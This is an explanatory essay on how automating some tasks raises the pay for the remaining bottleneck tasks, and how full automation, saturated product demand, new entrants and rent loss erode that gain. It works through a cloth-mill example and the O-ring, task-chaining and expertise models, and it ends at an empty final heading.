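# How bottleneck tasks shape wages when automation arrives in stages

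## Tasks, complements and bottlenecks

Automation shifts work from people to machines, including software. Economists have argued about its effect on pay for two centuries. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how David Ricardo assured Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers, but had changed his mind in print by 1821. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because it can do work that needs judgement and flexibility, which earlier machines could not.

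Machines rarely take over a whole production process at once. They take over some steps first, and the work people do on the remaining steps may become more valuable. That gain can disappear when machines take over those steps too. Economists explain this by breaking production down into tasks.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a single step of production that a firm can give to a person or a machine. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a survey of this way of modelling work, uses the smartphone as an example. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling them, checking the result, managing the stock and getting the phone to a shop. Craft workers, robots or less skilled workers with computerised equipment can do the assembly.

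A job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation*, a review of the research (Restrepo 2023), assumes that a machine can be a perfect substitute for a person within a single task, as when a robot welds car parts. This is a deliberate simplification, since early spinning machines still needed people to tend them, but it focuses attention on how tasks affect one another. A robot that replaces a worker at welding may make the same worker more valuable at fitting and inspection.

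Automating a task differs from automating a job. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks and people still do the others. Under full automation, machines can do every task, and production no longer needs people. How automation affects a worker depends on which tasks that worker can do. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor 2015) gives the example of a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator. That worker's wage will generally fall as excavators spread, while a colleague with the same job title who can drive one has much better prospects.

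### A mill with two tasks

A hypothetical cloth mill has 100 workers. Each cloth needs four hours of spinning, which turns raw cotton into yarn, and one hour of weaving. With 80 people spinning and 20 weaving, the mill makes 20 cloths an hour. If a cloth sells for $10 and labour is the only cost, five hours of work bring in $10, so the mill can pay everyone $2 an hour.

Now a machine does the spinning for $1 per cloth. If all 100 workers could weave, they could make 100 cloths an hour. But suppose only the original 20 weavers know how. Output stays at 20 cloths an hour, because extra yarn is useless without someone to weave it. Weaving is now the bottleneck task, the essential task that limits the mill's output. A weaver makes one cloth an hour, which sells for $10 and costs $1 to spin, so a rival mill could offer a weaver up to $9 an hour without losing money. The 80 spinners have nothing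 to do in the mill unless they learn to weave.

The weavers' pay can rise more than fourfold even though they work no faster. Total pay in the mill still falls, from $200 an hour to at most $180, and the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) drops from 100% to 90%.

Then a second machine takes over weaving, also at $1 per cloth, and the mill needs no labour. A weaver who wants the work has to match the machine's price, so the most she can earn drops from $9 an hour to $1, half of what she earned before any machine arrived. British cotton went through a much messier version of this sequence between 1760 and 1840, with spinning mechanised first and weaving decades later.

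If all 100 workers can weave, their pay depends on demand, even with the same machine and skills, because buyers will not take five times as much cloth at $10. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 2 at every price, the mill can sell 100 cloths at about $4.47 each. This leaves about $3.47 an hour for each weaver, nearly three-quarters more than the old wage of $2. If the elasticity is 1, buyers spend the same $200 whatever the price, so cloth falls to $2 and a weaver's wage halves to $1. That $1 buys more cloth than the old $2 did, but less of everything else.

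Restrepo thinks economists put too much weight on demand elasticities when they generalize from one trade to the whole economy. These elasticities govern how much business shifts between firms and industries, and such shifts have no clear implication for overall wages. That seems right for workers who can change trades, but the demand for cloth matters a great deal to a weaver who can't.

### Complements and the elasticity of substitution

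Spinning and weaving are complements because doing more of one makes it more valuable to do more of the other. Much of Autor's explanation for why work survives relies on this relation. In his view, automation generally complements the tasks it cannot replace, because most production needs several kinds of input and improving one does not remove the need for the rest.

Cloth is an extreme case, since no quantity of yarn can stand in for weaving. Most production has some give in it, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how much. If spinning becomes 1% cheaper relative to weaving, and producers respond by using 0.5% more spinning relative to weaving, then σ is 0.5. In the mill σ is zero. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo assume a value between 0 and 1 for tasks in general. They combine tasks with a standard formula, which for two equally important tasks reads:

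output = [½ × spinning^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × weaving^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If spinning and weaving each start at one unit, and machines multiply the spinning by 100 while the weaving stays the same, the outcome depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks.

| | Output | Value of one more unit of weaving, in units of output | Weaving's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
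| 100 times the spinning, σ = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 100 times the spinning, σ = 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in spinning not quite doubles output, and further spinning can never raise it past 2. Weaving limits output, and nearly all the income goes to the people who do it. With σ at 2, the same increase raises output thirtyfold because spinning can substitute for weaving. An extra unit of weaving becomes more valuable in this case too, but weaving no longer limits output and its share of income shrinks. For this reason, economists who work with task models usually call tasks complements (strictly, "gross complements") only when σ is below 1.

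### The productivity effect and the displacement effect

Automation pushes on wages from two sides. Production becomes cheaper or larger, which raises the demand for labour: this is the productivity effect. Machines also take over tasks that people did, which lowers the demand for those people: this is the displacement effect. Acemoglu and colleagues write the balance as an equation. In its simplest version, where workers cannot move into other groups' tasks and the changes are small, it comes to this:

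% change in a group's wage = (1/σ) × (% growth in output − % of the group's tasks lost to machines)

If σ is 0.5 and machines take 2% of the spinners' tasks while output grows by 1%, the spinners' wage changes by 2 × (1 − 2), a fall of 2%. The same automation raises the weavers' wage by 2 × 1, or 2%, because output grows and they lose no tasks. The spinners' wage would rise only if output grew by more than 2%.

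Whether output grows that much depends on how much money the machine saves. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) uses the self-checkout kiosk as the standard bad case. The kiosk moves the scanning from cashiers to customers, but groceries hardly get cheaper and nobody hires more people elsewhere. Economists call this "so-so" automation. Restrepo shows that a group's real wage falls only when the savings are small and the displaced workers cannot easily move to other tasks. If they can move after a small pay cut, the loss spreads thinly over everyone and the productivity effect offsets it. If the savings are large enough, the productivity effect outweighs the loss even for the displaced workers.

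American data show the displacement effect clearly. Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups. This comparison leaves out any effect automation had on everyone's pay, so it cannot show how far the exposed groups' real wages fell, or whether all of them fell.

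### Output per worker and the value of one more worker

Acemoglu and Johnson point out in the 2023 essay that employers look at the marginal product when they hire, meaning what one more worker would add. People often expect wages to follow productivity, but the usual measure of productivity is average output per worker.

In the mill example, average output per worker can rise while a spinner's marginal product falls. Suppose the owner keeps the twenty weavers and dismisses the eighty spinners after the spinning machine arrives. Average output per worker rises fivefold, from a fifth of a cloth an hour to one cloth an hour. Before the machine, losing one spinner would have reduced output by a fifth of a cloth an hour, assuming the weavers could help with the spinning. Now the mill makes as much cloth as before without any spinners, so a spinner's marginal product is zero.

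The same distinction underlies an objection to Autor. His 2014 paper on which tasks computers can do said that machines complement construction workers, who get through a staggering amount of work in a day with cranes and excavators. A February 2015 post from Equitable Growth, *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, replied that this describes the workers' average product, whereas two inputs are complements only if more of one raises the *marginal* product of the other. The post's definition is correct, and weavers meet it but spinners do not. The post is less convincing when it cites the falling US labour share as a sign that computers had become substitutes for labour, because the labour share can fall while the remaining workers' pay rises, as happens in the mill.

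In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, automation always raises the average wage across all workers in proportion to the gain in overall productivity, though the gain may be tiny and some groups may still lose. This result requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and machine prices that do not rise as firms buy more. In their 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Johnson accept that average and marginal product move together when returns are constant and the price of capital does not change, but add that this is not guaranteed in general. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether those assumptions describe a real economy during a rapid build-out of machines.

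### Two claims

The story of the mill contains two separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

**Partial automation can raise pay for the tasks that remain.** The weavers got their raise because spinning could not replace weaving, few other people could weave, and the price of cloth did not fall. Autor gives much the same conditions: workers must supply the tasks that machines complement, too many newcomers must not enter the work, and demand has to hold up. Employers must also compete for workers, or workers must be able to bargain, because $9 was only the most a mill could afford to pay. MIT's Stone Center, in *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), also says that wages rise only if workers have enough power and there are new tasks or new demand in complementary sectors.

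Complementarity between tasks does not guarantee lasting wage growth either. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines steadily more productive, which raises wages, but people also crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers them. When tasks are strong enough complements, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stop growing. Wages keep growing in the model when tasks substitute easily for one another, because automation then does not keep shrinking the set of tasks left to people.

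**Automating the remaining tasks can reverse the gain.** No mill would run a loom that can weave but costs $12 per cloth, so wages would not change. Weavers who can move to some other scarce task may keep most of their gain. If the loom is cheap enough to run and the weavers have no such task to move to, its cost sets their wage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches this result for an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, by which Restrepo means the work that growth cannot do without, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. In the mill, the equivalent wage is $1 an hour. A cheaper loom would lower it, but with a loom that cost $5 per cloth, the weavers would still earn more than they did before the first machine arrived.

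## How automating some tasks in a job raises the value of the rest

In the cloth mill, different people did the spinning and the weaving, so the spinning machine helped the weavers and left the spinners without work. In most jobs today, one person does many tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others. Whether that makes her more valuable depends on how the tasks combine.

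### Kremer's O-ring theory

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure led the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that if a product is worth something only when every step goes well, the effects of skill at each step multiply instead of adding up.

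Suppose a job has ten tasks and a mistake in any of them ruins the product. A worker who gets each task right 99% of the time makes a good product 90% of the time, while one who gets each task right 90% of the time does so only 35% of the time.

Because the tasks' success rates multiply, improving one task is also worth more when the others are done well. If nine tasks each succeed 90% of the time, making the tenth one percentage point more reliable adds about 0.4 points to the success rate of the whole job. If the nine each succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.9 points. Autor uses Kremer's theory to illustrate his view that automation complements the tasks it cannot replace.

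### Gans and Goldfarb's model

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds to Kremer's theory a worker who has limited time and can move hours between tasks.

The worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. When she does a task herself, its quality is a times the hours she spends on it, where a is her productivity and is the same for every task. Output is all the qualities multiplied together. Since the tasks are alike, she does best by giving each one h/n hours:

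output before automation = (ah/n)^n

The firm can also rent a machine for any task, at a cost of r per task. The machine does the task at a fixed quality, θ. If the firm rents machines for k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k that remain:

output after automation = θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

Setting the second expression above the first and solving for θ gives the machine quality above which output rises:

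θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The term ah/n is the quality of the worker's original work. It is multiplied by a term that is less than 1 as long as she keeps at least one task, so a machine can do worse work than she did and still raise output. When a machine takes over one of ten tasks, 39% of her original quality is enough. The focus effect, which is the gain from spending the freed time on the remaining tasks, makes up the difference.

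The table below covers a job of ten tasks, with machines exactly as good as the worker originally was. The last column shows how good a machine must be at each task for automating it to raise output, given that machines already do the earlier ones.

| Tasks done by machines | Output (before automation = 1) | Machine quality needed for this task (worker's original quality = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
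| 2 | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 39 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 37 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.48 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Output rises until machines do six tasks and then falls. The machines are no worse at the seventh task than at the first, but by then the worker does her remaining tasks better than she did at the start. When she has two tasks left, she does each at five times her original quality. Handing one of them to a machine doubles the quality of the other but cuts the quality of the automated task to a fifth of what it was.

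### The last human task

When nine of a job's ten tasks are automated, the worker puts all her hours into the last one and does it ten times as well as before. Replacing her with a machine that only matches her original quality would cut output from 10 to 1. Output rises only if the machine is more than ten times as good as she was at the start, or more than n times as good in a job of n tasks. Gans and Goldfarb describe this as a rising "barrier" to automating the last tasks (quoted in Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 440*, 2026).

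Cost can overcome the barrier before quality does. Dismissing the worker saves her wage w, but the firm must rent one more machine and accept the change in output. If p is the price of a unit of output, the firm does better without her when

w > p × θ^(n−1) × (ah − θ) + r

In the example, she adds nine units of output, so the firm replaces her only if her wage exceeds the value of those nine units plus one machine's rent. As θ approaches ah, her advantage shrinks to zero, and the firm would replace her at any wage above r. Firms also have a strong reason to look for such a machine, because they save a whole salary only when they automate the last task.

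In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for a general audience, Gans writes that the effect on pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may contribute more than ever while the firm's alternative to employing her also improves.

### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

A firm that considers tasks one at a time can make the wrong decision, because each machine changes the value of the next. Suppose the ten-task job produces one unit of output before automation. The first machine adds 1.6 units and the second adds another 3.4. If each machine rents for the equivalent of 2 units, a firm that tries only one will return it, while a firm that installs two will come out ahead.

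Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may automate tasks in bundles even when machines improve smoothly. With the same rent of 2 units, the firm in the example automates nothing until machine quality reaches about 80% of the worker's original quality, and then it automates four tasks at once. A period without visible change in a job is therefore weak evidence that the technology has stalled.

Gans and Goldfarb use the same reasoning to criticize exposure indices, which score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. The best known comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. Imas reports that, by its measure, language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because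 they add up the risk task by task. In the ten-task example, the worker can help to produce the most output when the score is 60%. She is still indispensable at 90%, but another ten points make her unnecessary.

The objection is fair, but it applies more to how people use the scores than to the scores themselves. Imas points out that Eloundou and her co-authors defined exposure as AI's capacity to speed up a task, not as job loss. There is also some evidence that it matters how exposure is spread across tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which higher average exposure reduced demand for labour, while exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it because workers moved to the remaining tasks.

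### More output does not always mean more pay

The table covers only output. Gans and Goldfarb make a weaker claim about pay, which is that labour income *can* rise under partial automation because machines increase the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks.

The worker with five tasks left now helps produce 32 units where she used to produce one. As with the weavers in the mill, her pay rises only if the price of the product doesn't fall, few other people can do those tasks, and firms compete to hire her.

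The effect on wages depends heavily on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish between the expert and inexpert tasks in an occupation. When automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. When it removes the most complex tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and their entry tends to lower wages even though productivity has risen. Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software. The clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and deals with clients, so clerks who are good at this work may earn more while the number of clerks falls. The O-ring model omits the distinction between expert and inexpert tasks because all its tasks are equally hard.

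### Who is good at the tasks that remain

Workers with the same job title also differ in their skills, but Gans and Goldfarb's model treats a worker as equally productive at every task. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a different mix of skills and ask who gains when the content of a job changes.

In this example, an office job consists of processing records and dealing with customers, and output is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. Any of three people could do the job. Software then takes over the records and processes them equally well whoever holds the job. The figures in the last two columns are comparable across the three people only within each column.

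| | Skill with records | Skill with customers | Relative output before | Relative output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Carol | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Ann and Ben were equally valuable before the change, and any exposure index would have given them the same score. Ben is now worth more than twice as much to the firm as Ann. No one would have hired Carol before, because she was hopeless with records, but she is now the best of the three.

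Freund and Mann estimate something like this for the American economy. They group about 19,000 detailed tasks into 38 categories and infer people's skills from a long-running survey of their jobs and earnings. If someone has worked as a software engineer and as an economist, for instance, they can infer how well she codes from the first job and then how well she writes from the second. Bundling is nearly universal, with only 2% of occupations having a single task that takes up more than half the working time.

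In one simulation, language models automate information processing, which is common in office and administrative work. People who chose those jobs because they excelled at information processing leave for their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better with customers or at coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs once weak information-processing skills no longer keep them out.

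Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises in the simulation, largely because different people now hold the jobs. When the original workers are followed over time, the more exposed ones tend to do worse, so a rise in an occupation's average pay can hide losses among the people who were there first. These results are projections from a model, not measurements of what AI has done.

Even a careful trial of automation inside a single firm can show different winners and losers from a trial across an industry. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's theory to workers who perform two tasks. In that theory, firms tend to gather workers of similar overall ability, so colleagues who are better at one task are often worse at the other. In the wider workforce, people who are better at one task may well be better at the other too.

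### When the order of the tasks matters

In the O-ring model, it doesn't matter whether the automated tasks are adjacent. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that adjacency is very important for AI, because people have to check what AI produces and one check can cover several steps.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps in one run, and she would check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run an AI chain. Every extra step makes the run less likely to succeed, but it does not add another check. If checking the final step takes time t, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the worker repeats the run until it works, and the expected cost in her time is

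t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Having AI do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last, can lead a firm to give AI a task that people do better. Suppose a job has three consecutive steps. The first takes a person 25 minutes, and AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking AI's work also takes 25 minutes. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 minutes to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. If the firm decides step by step, it gives the first two to the person and the third to AI, for an expected total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the person checks only the end, each run takes 4 minutes to check and succeeds about one time in four, so the expected total, including repeated runs, is 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the second step as well, to avoid interrupting the chain.

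The order of steps can determine whether a firm uses AI at all. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two of which suit AI. If the steps that suit AI alternate with the others, the fastest plan is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that suit AI are adjacent, AI can do both with one check, and the whole job takes about 24 minutes.

These results are in tension with the rising barrier to automating the last human task. Gans and Goldfarb assume that poor machine work stays in the product and lowers the value of all the other work. Demirer and colleagues assume that the worker spots a failed run, discards it and tries again, so poor quality only adds time. Which assumption is more accurate probably varies by job. A program that crashes is easy to reject and redo, but a legal argument with a subtle flaw may pass the check and spoil the whole case.

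The evidence so far supports the idea that AI takes on chains of consecutive tasks, though it doesn't measure pay. Demirer and colleagues combined task lists for American occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. People used AI for consecutive tasks far more often than chance would predict, and among similar tasks, those next to tasks done with AI were more likely to be done with AI too. In jobs where the tasks suited to AI were scattered, people used it for fewer of them. One weakness is that a language model supplied the order of tasks within each occupation, but people also used AI for consecutive steps in a separate set of business processes whose order practitioners had written down.

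### When firms redraw the job

Gans and Goldfarb assume that the same worker keeps all the tasks that machines don't take over, but a firm may prefer to divide the job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu observe that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to split up a job.

In Demirer and colleagues' model, jobs stay broad where handing work from one person to another is expensive. A firm pays a worker for all the skills her job requires, even when she is using none of them, so a professor who wipes the board does so at a professor's wage. The university could hire someone cheaper to wipe it, but the lecture would have to stop while the work changed hands, and the delay would cost more than the lower wage saved.

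AI creates reasons both to keep jobs broad and to split them. A worker at the end of a chain needs only the skill to check the result, so keeping her in a broad job costs less. But the time she loses in a hand-off also costs less, and AI can write the notes the next person needs, which makes the work easier to split. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

The model implies a less favorable outcome for the worker than the focus effect does. Her pay depends on the skills her job demands, and nobody needs the skills for the steps inside a chain. Unless the firm gives her other skilled work, her wage falls as output per hour rises.

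Radiology is the usual example of a job that resists splitting. According to notes from a Princeton talk on AI and jobs, tasks can be hard to separate because, for example, they need to be synchronised or knowledge from one helps with another. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but years later their specialty remains among the best paid, with record hiring. Gans describes how a hospital could still reorganise the work, either by combining consultation with oversight of the AI in one broad role or by giving consultation to a senior doctor and the AI to a separate specialist.

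In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job whose workers used to do the automated work. If the market price of expertise stays the same, wages in his model follow the most expert task in a job, so a worker who loses that task loses pay, however much time she gains for her other tasks.

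### How much of the gain is realistic

A 39-fold rise in a worker's output after machines take over six of her ten tasks is unrealistic. The figure comes largely from multiplying the qualities of the ten tasks together. Doubling all ten qualities makes output 1,024 times as large, an increase never seen in a real office or factory.

A simple correction is to take the tenth root of the product, so that doubling every quality only doubles output. The gains then shrink to 10% with one task automated, 44% with six and 26% with nine. They still peak at six tasks and vanish when the tenth is automated, and the last machine still has to be ten times as good as the worker originally was. The prediction that firms will adopt machines in bundles is less robust. In the corrected version, each further machine that only matches the worker's original quality adds less than the one before, so firms would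 install such machines one by one. The chains of Demirer and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect sudden jumps in adoption, because the jumps there come from tasks sharing a single check.

The focus effect also depends on workers being able to move their time freely between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most of the recent models of AI and work, including Gans and Goldfarb's, allow workers to shift effort between tasks, and that very few examine workers whose ability to do so is limited. A nurse whose paperwork is automated may have to spend the freed time waiting for the next patient.

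*Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones, as when reading raw data helps an analyst interpret it. Workers in the model therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more. This is nearly the reverse of the O-ring pattern, in which automating the first tasks brings gains and automating the last ones wipes them out.

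Quality also has a ceiling, which is 100% if quality means the chance of getting a task right. The worker in the earlier example gets each of ten tasks right 90% of the time. If a machine that is just as reliable takes over one task, she has enough time to do the other nine perfectly, assuming extra time keeps improving her work at the same rate. The product then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%, which is the full 2.6-fold gain. Automating a second task cannot improve her work further, and the success rate drops to 81% because each machine fails 10% of the time.

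Further machines do save her time. With five machines, she can finish her five remaining tasks perfectly in five-ninths of the hours she used to need. The firm can use the rest of her day to make more products, if customers will buy them, or make the same number with fewer people.

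## How product demand, new entrants and invention erode the gain

When a worker produces more in a day, her employer has to find buyers for the extra output. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows that if output per worker rises by 1%, employment changes by ε − 1 percent, where ε is the demand elasticity. The result assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on every saving.

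Suppose output per worker doubles, so the price halves. If ε stays the same as the price falls, customers buy 2^ε times as much, and each unit takes half the work. The number of workers needed changes by a factor of

2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε−1)

With an elasticity of 1.5, an industry of 1,000 workers needs 1,414. With an elasticity of 0.5, it needs 707.

This calculation holds the wage constant and lets the number of workers change. A bottleneck task that few people can do is closer to the opposite case, where the number of workers is fixed and the wage adjusts. The price must then fall until customers buy twice the output, and revenue per worker changes by a factor of 2^(1−1/ε). Pay rises by 26% if the elasticity ε is 1.5 and halves if it is 0.5. Whether the wage or the number of workers adjusts, workers gain only if the elasticity is above 1.

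### When customers have enough

Demand elasticity can change greatly over the life of an industry. In 1958, American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and by 2011 they employed 16,000. Employment in basic steelmaking fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen points out that both industries had earlier added jobs for decades while output per worker rose quickly. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of the cloth rose a hundredfold, so making it took more than three times as much labour.

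Bessen's explanation starts from the different uses people have for a product. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but will buy cotton curtains only if cloth is cheap. A price cut therefore brings in many new uses when cloth is expensive, but fewer once it is cheap and people already have most of the cloth they want.

Suppose, for example, that the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard, and that people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Suppose also that wages stay constant and the price falls only because output per worker rises.

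| Price per yard | Output per worker (at $8 = 1) | Cloth sold (% of the most people could use) | Demand elasticity | Workers needed (at $8 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| $5 | 1.6 | 50 | 1 | 156 |
| $2 | 4 | 80 | 0.25 | 100 |
| $1 | 8 | 90 | 0.11 | 56 |

Employment peaks at $5 because that is where total spending on cloth peaks, and spending on cloth is what pays the workers.

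Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He calls these figures very rough. His model reproduces the rise and fall of employment in all three industries well, except during the Depression, the Second World War and the later years when imports cut textile and steel jobs. But he fitted the demand curves to the whole period, so the match doesn't show that the model could have predicted employment in advance.

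None of this required full automation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Textile mills could shed about 95% of their production workers and still need people for some of the work. A reversal can therefore come from product demand while people still do the bottleneck task. Bessen measured jobs, not pay, and a shrinking industry need not mean lower wages for workers who can move to another one.

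Bessen also argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster if the elasticity of demand is above 1, contrary to the common view that it destroys more of them. That is correct, but faster change also uses up the unmet demand sooner. In the made-up market, employment peaks once output per worker has risen by 60%. That takes 16 years at 3% a year, roughly the historical rate in cotton textiles, and less than two years at 30%. Bessen limited his forecast for AI to ten or twenty years, partly because AI could saturate markets such as finance and health care, where demand may now be elastic.

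### Newcomers to the task

Even where demand holds up, high pay attracts new workers, who push the wage back down. In the cloth mill, assuming a demand elasticity of 2, a weaver could earn up to $9 an hour when only twenty people knew how to weave, but about $3.47 when all hundred did. How long the higher wage lasts depends largely on how long weaving takes to learn. British handloom weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers crowded into it.

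Automation can make an occupation easier to enter by removing its expert tasks, or harder to enter by removing its simple ones. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson tested this idea on four decades of American data. They assume that a worker must be able to do every task in her occupation that machines do not do, and that more expert workers can do everything less expert ones can. Pay and employment should then move in opposite directions, because an occupation that becomes easier to enter gains workers and pays them less.

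The main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
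| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used software that represents the meaning of text as numbers to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday writing and typical of a particular field. Dispatchers no longer reroute telegraph and submarine cable circuits, so their work became less expert. Proofreaders no longer place proof and copy side by side on a reading board, so their remaining work is more expert on average.

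When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. Occupations whose task lists grew by 10%, however, had about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. So the number of tasks an occupation has lost is a poor guide to its pay unless we also know which tasks they were.

The results fit the theory, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also accept that accounting clerks may have declined for a reason closer to Bessen's, because rising productivity satisfied the demand for their work. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming a demand elasticity above 1. They also cannot separate pay changes for people who stayed in an occupation from changes in who worked there.

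A further test covered only the automation of routine tasks. The pay results were clear, but the employment result appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations where jobs had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Their reason was that their model assumes every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines cannot do. But these four are probably the closest cases in the data to full automation, so the study, though good evidence about partial automation, is weak evidence about what comes after it.

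Workers whose own expertise has lost its value may also compete for a bottleneck task in another occupation, because more expert workers can do less expert work.

### Why high pay attracts machines

Firms will spend more on a machine to do a task when the task pays more. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) studies jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this extra pay a rent. It can come from union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining, or a firm's decision to pay well so that staff work hard. The paper's definition excludes extra pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions.

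Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour in a job like this and could earn $20 elsewhere. A machine can do her job for $22 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by installing it, but she loses $7. The economy is $2 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $22 and frees labour that produces only $20 elsewhere. If her skill were scarce enough that other employers would also pay her $27, the same machine would leave the economy $5 an hour better off, but the firm's incentive to buy it would be the same.

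Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. Losing this extra pay accounts for about a fifth of the fall in relative wages among the groups most exposed to automation. Within these groups, wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell 1.5 to nearly 2 times as steeply as wages near the bottom.

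This pattern could also arise if machines took over the work of the more skilled people in each group. As a second test for lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore check whether workers moved out of industries and occupations with other signs of high rents, such as low quit rates. Workers did move out of them, and the shift was larger for groups more exposed to automation.

Their boldest estimate is that automation's cost savings raised US productivity by 3% over the whole period, but that the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of this gain. This estimate depends more heavily on their model, which assumes that the extra pay in these jobs does not shrink when a machine could do the work. If workers accept lower pay to keep their jobs, firms have less reason to replace them and the economy loses less.

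High wages also influence which machines inventors develop. *Induced Automation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) examined machinery patents and wages in 41 countries. When low-skilled wages rose by 1% in the markets an inventing firm sold to, the firm produced 2–5% more automation inventions, but its other machinery inventions did not increase. This is direct evidence that higher wages encourage automation, although it concerns low-skilled workers, not experts at a bottleneck.

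Low pay can offer some protection from automation for the same reason. In Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), *Automation and Polarization*, machines take over middle-skill tasks first because people do the simplest tasks so cheaply that automating them saves little. In their model, this protection ends once machines become cheap enough to take over the low-skill tasks too, and the lowest-paid workers then suffer most.

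### The incentive to automate the last task

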